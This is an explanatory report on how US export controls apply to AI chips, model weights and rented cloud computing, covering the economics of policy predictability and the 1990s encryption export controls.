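# Predictability of export controls on AI model weights and cloud customer verification

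## How US export controls treat software, model weights and rented computing

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries. Governments apply such controls mostly to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption programs and fast computers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to hold back advanced AI in China, at first by restricting the chips used to train and run large models. In January 2025 it added a control on some trained models but never enforced it, and in November 2026 it extended the chip controls to computing power rented over the internet.

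These rules affect more than American exporters. A company in Europe or Southeast Asia that plans a data center around American chips has to guess whether the next change in US policy will cut off its supply or restrict its choice of customers. Companies in China study the same rules to find what they still allow. Much of the argument between the US government, its allies and the industry is about details of wording that seem minor, beginning with the meaning of "export".

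### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President authority to control exports of dual-use items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

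The EAR's definition of an export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), covers an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending a file abroad. It also covers the deemed export, which means giving a foreign person inside the United States access to controlled technology or source code. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so letting a Chinese engineer read controlled design documents in a California office counts as an export to China. Deemed exports don't include access to object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read.

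The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* (2016), a companion section, defines a release to include visual inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, as well as conversation about it. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary of export terms, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

Two further terms apply after an item has left the United States. A reexport, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined it, is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or a release of technology to a foreign national outside the United States. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The second term has become important for data centers, because a center can change what it does with its chips without moving them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final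 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule covers such a change.

All this applies only to items "subject to the EAR", but these include many foreign-made goods. Some are covered because they contain more than a minimal share of controlled US content. Others can be covered even with no American parts, under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods that a foreign plant makes with US technology, software or equipment. Without that rule the chip controls would be much weaker, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips and could ship them directly to China. BIS has extended its use of the rule further. In May 2025 it announced a presumption that the Ascend 910 chips of Huawei, a Chinese company, are products of this kind and so under US jurisdiction, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the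 Toaster* (2025). An ally's firms may therefore need permission from Washington to sell their own products to a third country.

### How a license requirement arises

A list-based control starts with the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as regional stability. AI chips, for example, are listed under 3A090. The exporter finds the item's entry, then checks whether its reasons for control require a license for the destination. A buyer who has the item's datasheet and the delivery address can usually work out whether a license is required before signing a contract.

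An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do, and it can require a license for a destination that otherwise raises no concern. The new control on data centers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an end-use control because it depends on whom the data center will serve. The exporter cannot learn this from a datasheet, so it has to find out about its customer and often about its customer's customers.

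BIS can use an is-informed letter to tell a specific company that a particular export now needs a license, without changing the published rules. Competitors and foreign customers may learn of the letter only if someone discloses it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received the first such letter about an AI model in June 2026.

End-use controls usually depend on "knowledge", which is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it when a company ignores warning signs. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, says in its guide to the 2023 chip rules that one employee's knowledge counts as the whole firm's. BIS also publishes "red flags" that oblige a company to ask more questions. One from 2023 applies when a factory receives a design with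 more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET found that firms often go far beyond the text of the rules to be safe. The standard makes deliberate ignorance a poor defense, but it also leaves honest exporters unable to tell in advance how much checking will be enough.

Export controls depend partly on the destination's country group. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not in it, so the chip rules name Macau separately. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile concerns, while A:5 and A:6 contain friendly countries. Since October 2023, the chip rules have also depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, are headquartered. In CSET's examples from that year, an application to send Nvidia's H100 chip to a Saudi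 subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably succeed. An application to send it to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, which is Chinese, would probably be refused, and one for a German subsidiary of Tencent could expect a case-by-case review.

A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter ship without an ordinary license if it meets the exception's conditions. An exception can still require an application. Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, as CSET described it in 2023, a seller of gaming chips to China had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping, while a sale of the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam needed no license.

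Where no exception applies, the outcome depends heavily on how BIS reviews license applications. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China from that presumption to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. This reopened the Chinese market for these chips while keeping them on the control list.

### Measuring a chip

The controls on AI chips need a number that separates restricted chips from the rest, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

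TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a datasheet already includes the doubling. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and the scores of all the processing units on the chip are added together.

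Take the H100. NVIDIA lists the main version at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed on matrices with zeros in a suitable pattern. BIS counts only dense matrices, without the shortcut, so the speed to use is half, or about 989.5. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and each operation counts half as much, so the result is the same. (Somebody who copied the headline figure into the formula would get 31,664.)

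The strictest category, 3A090.a, begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA (2022). That gives it a TPP of 4,992, only 4 percent above the threshold.

A single threshold would encourage buyers to use more chips that each fall just below it. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, with a die of 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19. According to CSET, density lets BIS cover smaller modern chips without also covering old or gaming ones.

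Numerical limits like these are the most predictable part of the system and the easiest to design around. The original 2022 rule also limited how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia legally built chips for the Chinese market that stayed under that limit, and a year later BIS dropped the criterion and rewrote the test.

### Why a file is harder to control than a machine

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, fairly ordinary software and enough chips can run the model or alter it, including by training away its safeguards. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights make a file of about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. NVIDIA sells a version of the H100 with 188 gigabytes of memory for running models with up to 70 billion weights. The most advanced models are larger, but the storage they need doesn't stop anyone from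 taking them.

Chips are scarce and made in known numbers, each can be in only one place, and a smuggler has to move them physically across a border. Model weights can be copied at almost no cost and sent abroad over a network, where no customs officer is in a position to see them. Because copying leaves the original in place, a theft need not show up in any inventory. A government that regrets exporting chips can at least cut off further supply, but a recipient of weights can make all the copies it needs. A control on weights therefore has to work before the first unauthorized copy is made, and depends heavily on the developer's own security. Chip controls still help after a copy has been made, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware.

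The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat publicly available software as subject to the EAR, and a file that anyone can download cannot be controlled anyway. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, limited the control to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights publicly.

### Rented computing: the opinions of 2009 and 2014

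A foreign customer can rent time on someone else's machines, so it may not need to acquire chips or model files. US export law barely addressed such rentals for almost eighteen years.

In October 2008 a company, whose name BIS has not published, wrote to ask how the EAR applied to cloud computing, then a new business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, an official answer to one party's question. The Bureau reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the EAR. If the provider also sends the user controlled software or non-public manuals, that part is an export, but the computing is not.

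BIS therefore concluded that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took abroad. The customer would be the party that benefited from such an export. But the EAR reserved the word "exporter" for someone in the United States, so if the customer was abroad, a literal reading left the export with no exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this reasoning inconsistent with the usual treatment of services.

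The one restriction that survived requires Americans to get a license for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed that this covers cloud computing, but it can't have restricted much in practice. The company had told BIS that a provider cannot see what its customers run, and a provider with no duty to ask who they are will seldom know about a weapons program.

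Later opinions extended the approach. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, reported that under a January 2011 opinion, a cloud provider needed no deemed-export license for foreign employees who administered its systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed software that customers use on a remote server and never download. BIS concluded that no software is exported, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back. It applied this reasoning even to a foreign government using encryption software that would need a license as a download, but allowed that technology might be exported. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the foreign user works with the program exactly as if it were on a local drive.

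The objection is stronger for AI than it was for photo editing. Under the 2014 reasoning, a customer in Beijing who sends questions to a model on a server in Virginia receives answers but no weights, so the model has not been exported. Under the 2009 reasoning, a Chinese company barred from buying a single H100 could rent thousands of them in a third country. BIS wrote in October 2023 that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing and was still considering a response. The response that took effect came in November 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

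Companies had built a global business on these letters, although the letters were never a firm promise. The 2009 opinion ends with a warning that different facts may bring different obligations. But BIS still listed all three publicly under *Advisory Opinions* in May 2026, so a foreign data center operator could reasonably have taken them for settled policy.

### Who can change the rules, and how fast

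The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to propose a regulation, take public comments and normally wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. It also lets people harmed by a regulation ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. *Administrative procedure*, the U.S. Code section that codifies this part of the 2018 Act, exempts export controls from both requirements, with narrow exceptions for penalty cases. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it can't use the Administrative Procedure Act, which is how American businesses ordinarily fight regulations.

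Congress wrote the same exemption into the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export control statute exempt from that kind of judicial review. The earlier provision, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002), had a clause on public participation "to the extent practicable", but the present section has no such clause. It does require the President to give two committees of Congress advance notice of any amendment to the EAR, with an explanation, but it sets no minimum notice period.

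BIS often issues interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public has commented on them. It released the November 2026 rule in the middle of the month. The rule took effect on the 19th, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. Some rules take effect even before they are published. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2 of that year, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A February 2025 correction to the chip entry also took effect before publication.

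Other parts of the government sometimes write the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An ally with good contacts at the Department of Commerce, BIS's parent department, would therefore have been talking to the wrong people.

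Courts have done little to clarify the rules. For example, the 2018 Act forbids fees in connection with license applications. When a 25 percent charge on chips bound for China raised questions about this prohibition in 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting it.

BIS can also stop applying a rule without repealing it. On May 14, 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the control on model weights. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which provisions still applied, since some restated older guidance.

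## What predictability means for allies and for adversaries

A company that wants to build a data center around American chips needs export rules that will stay stable for about as long as the data center operates. Its government, if allied with the United States, usually wants the same. Officials in Washington have a reason to refuse, because buyers in China can read the same rules and order the best product that is still legal. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should commit to fixed rules or stay free to change them without warning.

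Part of the trouble is that "predictable" covers several things, and a control can have some of them without the others.

### Five properties of a control

Clarity of text is how well a reader can tell from the published words what a control requires. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is very clear, while the "knowledge" standard is much less so.

Notice is the time between when a change is announced and when it takes legal effect. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* points out that the United States can impose controls quickly and alone, some of which take effect on release. It treats the difference between American and European institutions as a key obstacle to joint action.

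A rule's stability, meaning how long it lasts, has little to do with its clarity. The exact chip limits of 2022 lasted a year, while the hedged 2009 opinion on cloud computing held for almost eighteen years.

Controls are applied consistently when similar cases get similar answers. An applicant can understand the phrase "case-by-case review" and still have to guess the result. Is-informed letters can bind one company but not its competitor.

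Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to follow the wording of a control while defeating its purpose. Allies don't need this property for their own planning, but a government that issues controls needs it and may give up some of the other four properties to get it.

An adversary can use clarity, notice, stability and consistency. Clear rules let it see what is permitted. Notice gives it time to stockpile, and stability gives it time to earn back the cost of designing a product that falls outside the controls. If licensing officers are consistent, a smuggler can find out by trial and error which paperwork gets through. Allies don't need all four equally. A freight company with a shipment leaving on Friday needs clarity and hardly cares about next year's rule, whereas an investor can accept some vagueness at the edges if the main permission will last. A government therefore has some room to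 give its allies what they most need without giving an adversary everything it could use.

### Rules against standards

Lawyers have long had a version of this argument. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever judges the conduct decides afterwards what a standard required.

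A rule usually costs more to write, since the agency has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, since everyone who wants to comply, and every official or judge who applies it, has to work out the answer separately. Suppose an exact chip threshold costs BIS $5 million more to develop than a vague ban on "dangerous" chips, but saves exporters $50,000 in legal advice on each sale. The threshold pays for itself after 100 sales. This favors rules for common transactions and standards for rare or unusual ones.

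Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what that is. But rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. An agency can reduce these errors by adding detail, and Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from the choice between a rule and a standard. BIS did roughly this when it added performance density to TPP. The revised rule is harder to read, but a company can still calculate from a datasheet whether it applies.

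The analysis fits export controls imperfectly. An exporter can apply for a license before it ships, so it can find out what even a vague standard requires before the sale. For an investor that is often too late, because construction has already begun by the time the chips are ready to ship. The analysis also treats the cost of complying as common knowledge. A chip designer knows far better than BIS how much it would cost to give up performance on one measure and recover it on another, and this private knowledge makes gaming possible.

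### When vagueness works

The best formal argument for unpredictable rules comes from the economics of pay. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants a worker to divide effort fairly evenly between two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for them. If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for results on each task, the worker puts too much effort into the easier one. Offering a menu of such pay schemes doesn't solve the problem, because no menu gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

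The employer could announce two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random. The worker must decide how to divide effort between the tasks before learning which formula applies. A worker who dislikes risk will spread the effort as insurance. Examiners similarly keep the questions secret so that students study the whole syllabus.

A chip designer in the same position would not know whether the next control would be based on raw speed, density or the speed of connections between chips. It could no longer reduce just one and keep the rest, and might have to leave a margin on all three.

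However, Ederer and colleagues prove that some clear scheme does better than a vague one if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. Vagueness also exposes the worker to risk, which the employer has to offset with higher wages, but nobody compensates allied companies for the risk of a vague export control. And a state-backed Chinese firm may well tolerate more risk than a commercial cloud company in Malaysia or France, in which case the vagueness would mostly restrain the cloud company.

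Strategic ambiguity in military affairs looks like another argument for discretion. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that can pay to develop weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Some leaders of the big power are opportunists who would attack a country they knew was unarmed, but not one they knew was armed. If inspections reveal everything, the small power has a strong reason to arm. If the big power can't tell whether the small one is armed, that doubt protects the small power, which may then not develop the weapons. Both countries can be better off than under full inspection, although the big power will sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed.

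The argument works only if there is a small chance that the leader of the small power is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. Otherwise, a country with weapons would show them, and everyone could conclude that a country that showed none had none. The weapons program must also be cheap enough to be tempting. If the small power wouldn't arm even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

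Baliga and Sjöström's model applies only loosely to export controls. In the model, a country leaves others unsure about its own arsenal, whereas exporters and buyers are unsure what another government will allow. The effect on investment could also be the opposite. Doubt in the model substitutes for a costly weapons program, but doubt about the supply of American chips gives China a reason to spend more on making its own.

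### What uncertainty does to an investment

The argument about allies has a firmer theory behind it, which economists associate especially with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Handley and Limão (2022) explain in their survey, *Trade Policy Uncertainty*, that a firm that can't recover an investment once it is made has something to gain by waiting for news. More uncertainty can make waiting more valuable and so reduce investment today.

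Suppose a company in an allied country can build a data center for $1.0 billion. It will be worth $1.4 billion if access to American chips lasts and $0.5 billion if Washington revokes it. Call the chance of revocation p. The expected profit from building now, in billions, is

1.4(1 − p) + 0.5p − 1.0 = 0.4 − 0.9p

This reaches zero at p = 0.44, so if the only alternative were never to build, the company should go ahead at any risk below 44 percent.

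But suppose it can also wait a year, by which time the rule will be known. If access lasts, it builds then and makes $0.4 billion. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a dollar next year worth 90 cents today, that profit is worth $0.36 billion now. If Washington revokes access, the company doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.36(1 − p), and building now is better only if

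0.4 − 0.9p > 0.36(1 − p), which means p < 0.04 / 0.54, or about 7.4 percent.

| Chance of revocation | Build now ($ million) | Wait a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 360 |
| 5% | 355 | 342 |
| 7.4% | 333 | 333 |
| 20% | 220 | 288 |
| 44.4% | 0 | 200 |

When the chance of losing access is between 7 and 44 percent, the data center is a good investment, but a sensible company postpones it because a year's delay costs $40 million if access lasts and saves $500 million if it doesn't. Doubling the profit if access lasts, from $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion, would raise the 7 percent threshold only to about 14 percent. This is why Handley and Limão focus on downside risk when they measure uncertainty.

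The example also shows that the delay comes from uncertainty rather than strictness. At a 20 percent risk, the data center is worth $1.22 billion on average. If Washington instead imposed a permanent restriction that made it worth the same $1.22 billion, the company would build at once and make $220 million.

This result depends mainly on three assumptions: the company can't recover the money it has sunk, no rival will take the site or the grid connection in the meantime, and waiting a year resolves the uncertainty. If the third is wrong and the company will know no more next year than it does now, waiting only postpones the profit, and the threshold goes back to 44 percent. A permanently vague rule therefore makes investments less attractive but gives nobody a reason to pause. Firms have a reason to pause when a government announces that a rule is coming. If the government keeps announcing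 the rule without issuing it, firms can have a reason to pause each time.

### Evidence from tariffs

The best natural experiment on predictability comes from US trade with China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before then, the US charged its ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods, an average of 4 percent in 2000, but only under a temporary trade status. Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke that status, which would have raised the average tariff to 31 percent. The House voted to revoke it three times, but revocation never took effect. When China joined, the status became permanent, so the threat of higher tariffs disappeared while actual tariffs hardly changed.

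Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared industries that had faced large potential tariff increases with industries that had faced small ones. After the threat was removed, exports grew more in industries where it had been larger, but only where starting to export involves sunk costs, as the theory predicts. They estimate that removing the threat accounts for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. The gain to American consumers was equivalent to a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

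Removing a threat also lowers the average tariff that firms expect, so that lower average could still explain this effect. Handley and Limão use their model to separate the two explanations, attributing a large part of the effect to narrowing the range of possible tariffs around an unchanged average and the rest to fixing tariffs below that average.

Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, reached a different conclusion about the same episode. Looking at changes within each year, they found that importers stockpiled before the vote. By their estimate, traders put the risk of losing the status at only about 3.2 percent a year, and the expected tariff mattered more than the uncertainty around it. (At 3.2 percent, the company in the data center example would build immediately.) The cost of stockpiling discouraged new firms from entering the market.

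There is good evidence that a threat can reduce trade even if nobody carries it out, but economists disagree about how much of this effect is due to uncertainty itself. The estimates are hard to apply to chips, because a tariff takes a share of revenue, while a revoked license can leave a data center without its main input. The evidence on stockpiling does apply, and it complicates the case for giving allies predictability, since a known date gave buyers time to prepare.

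### What export controls cost the firms that sell

For export controls themselves, the most detailed study is *Securing Technological Leadership*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to its restricted lists, chiefly the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. They used supply-chain data to find the American companies that had been selling to those organizations. They compared each affected supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before the listing to three years after.

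Share prices of the affected suppliers fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, mostly within a few days. The loss was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent, employment by 6.6 percent, and operating profit by a quarter of its average. Within three years, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. *Navigating Geopolitical Risk*, a companion paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding these shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers sold shares in exporters to China in response.

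These figures measure the cost of losing customers to a control, and the study's design can't isolate the cost of uncertainty. If a listing makes every exporter to China nervous, the comparison firms are affected too, and that part of the effect cancels out. One result may reflect uncertainty: affected suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than similar firms did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared being held liable if an unlisted customer passed goods to a listed one, or feared further listings, and only the second fear is uncertainty about future policy.

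Investment did not fall significantly, although a fall would be expected if the option to wait were the main effect. But the affected firms were American sellers with many other customers (the average firm had 62), so the result is weak evidence about a foreign company whose whole project depends on one supplier.

The predictability of export controls doesn't settle whether they are worth having. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* models when a country should impose controls on its own, and finds that the United States has no motive to do so if it cares only about consumption. The arguments for having controls and for making them hard to predict both rest on security.

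### The case for discretion, and the replies

Officials who want discretion can cite the cloud computing opinions, whose stability suited Chinese AI companies just as well as allied data center operators. A government with discretion can close such a gap in the rules when it sees one, without giving buyers months to stock up. It can also act on intelligence that it can't publish.

Another attraction of a vague rule is that suppliers were cautious even toward unlisted customers. From Washington's point of view, firms were extending the control at their own expense, so BIS might get more restraint from a vague rule than it could specify in a precise one.

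Export controls can hurt American suppliers and help their foreign competitors. Crosignani and colleagues found that the listed Chinese firms quickly formed relationships with new Chinese suppliers, while their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) simulated a complete break in chip sales between the United States and China, and estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion. That scenario is extreme, and the paper's publisher, the think tank ITIF, argues for keeping chip controls to a minimum. Still, customers who can't tell whether American supply will last have a reason to look for other suppliers. That includes customers in allied countries, where users lost access to an American model almost overnight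 in June 2026.

Secrecy about the threshold may not last long, because an adversary that orders through many buyers will soon learn which orders succeed. A company that sells a product just below the threshold isn't necessarily gaming the rule. If BIS has set the threshold where the danger begins, it was willing to allow the sale of chips below it. Gaming is a problem when the threshold measures the wrong thing, as when Nvidia's chips for China met the limit on connection speed but were still useful for AI. BIS can fix that by adopting a better measure, without making the rule vague.

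One compromise is for BIS to commit to a fixed goal, such as keeping chips above a stated fraction of the best available performance out of Country Group D:5, and to revise the TPP threshold as that performance improves. An adversary could still design a chip to fall below the current threshold, but could not count on selling or using it for long. Allies would know which way the controls were heading and roughly who the next change might affect.

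The weakness of this plan is that a scheduled review gives companies a reason to wait until the uncertainty ends, much as the annual vote on China's tariff status did. BIS could reduce the problem by protecting what companies have already built. In the investment example, if the data center could keep its existing chips after a revocation and was then worth $0.8 billion instead of $0.5 billion, the company would build at once at any risk of revocation below about 17 percent. If the data center were still worth its full cost of $1.0 billion, the company would have no reason to wait.

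Protected sites would attract anyone looking for a way around the new threshold, so they would need inspections. Surprise does much less harm in inspections. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and found support in Belgian data on speeding. An operator that keeps to its license conditions can plan its business without knowing when the next inspection will be, just as drivers can know the speed limit without knowing when the police will check it.

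Washington could also use an agreement to promise stability to allies alone. Carballo, Handley and Limão (2022), in *Economic and Policy Uncertainty*, studied American exports around the 2008 financial crisis and estimated that exports to countries without a preferential trade agreement would have been 6.5 percent higher under one, because agreements reduce uncertainty. A chip agreement could work similarly if investors expected it to last. They would have less reason to expect that if BIS could still override it with an interim final rule that took effect the same week.

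## Encryption and high-performance computers in the 1990s

The United States had twice tried to control exports of fast-changing computing technology with numerical limits before it restricted AI chips. In the 1990s it limited the strength of encryption software that companies could sell abroad and the speed of computers they could ship to countries such as China and Russia. Officials gave up most of the encryption limits in 2000. They kept the computer limits but had to raise them so often that one lasted only a few weeks.

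### Encryption as a munition

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. For most of history, encryption was used mainly by governments and armies. That changed after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* dates the American debate over the public's right to use encryption to that discovery. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took an interest early. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could violate export control laws. The talk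 went ahead after the researchers consulted the university's lawyers.

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption exports because its regulations classed encryption as a munition. On December 30, 1996, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the munitions list except encryption designed for military use, and the Department of Commerce took over control of the rest. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required a license for exports to every country except Canada but treated products with short keys more leniently.

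Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second takes about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and about 10^22 years for 128 bits. Using a longer key takes almost no extra computation, so companies that followed the export limits were selling a deliberately weak product.

Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. Companies could export 56-bit products more freely only until the end of 1998, and only if they committed to "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. They had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the Bureau renewed their permission every six months if they kept to the plan. After the deadline, exporters could still service products they had sold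 and, under a license, sell existing customers more copies in proportion to what they already had.

The Bureau also kept encryption software under control even when anyone could download it, although other published software was exempt. Exporters could no longer cite availability abroad, because President Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even if foreign companies sold comparable products. Yet a printed book of source code, the form of a program that people write and read, needed no license, while the same code on a floppy disk did.

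### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The munitions rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to export the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped its claim to the paper.

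Bernstein sued in February 1995. A district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, then struck down the State Department's rules and, in 1997, the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected above all to the "boundless discretion" of officials. The Bureau could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and the regulations gave no further criteria. It had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Officials may value such discretion, but it can make the whole licensing scheme unconstitutional when a control covers speech.

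The majority's narrow holding did not treat all software as speech, and it left open the status of compiled object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people want encryption source code for what it does, and that Bernstein should have challenged only the application of the rules to his own work. A federal court in Ohio had reasoned similarly in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* observes that results generally depended on whether a court saw the code as essentially expressive or functional.

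The 1999 ruling in Bernstein's case never became settled precedent, although *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, from the digital rights group EFF, presents it as a victory. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without deciding it. The case ended in 2003, when the district judge held that Bernstein had no standing to sue. The same argument would also be harder to make for model weights, because they look more like object code than like something a scientist writes for colleagues to read.

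### Reviews and reports in place of licenses

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14, 2000. The White House had announced the policy four months earlier, so companies knew the direction of the change before they saw the text. The Bureau dropped the key-length limits for most buyers and widened License Exception ENC, which covers encryption. Seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained excluded.

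| Export | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| Any key length, to companies and individuals | Submit the product for a technical review, then ship after 30 days unless the Bureau objected |
| Retail products, to anyone, including governments | Submit the product for a technical review |
| Freely published source code | Send the Bureau the web address or a copy |
| Any product, to a US company's foreign subsidiary | No review |
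| Non-retail products, to foreign governments | Apply for a license |

Exporters of some products also had to report their sales twice a year. The Bureau estimated that each report would take four hours and a source-code notice five minutes. It also removed a risk posed by the "knowledge" standard by providing that posting source code where anyone could download it would not count as knowing that it would reach a forbidden country.

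In October, a second Bureau of Export Administration rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for the European Union and eight other allies. The Bureau had said in January that it would act to keep American exporters from losing out if the EU freed its own encryption trade. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that in December 2000 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that coordinates export control lists, removed their 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption.

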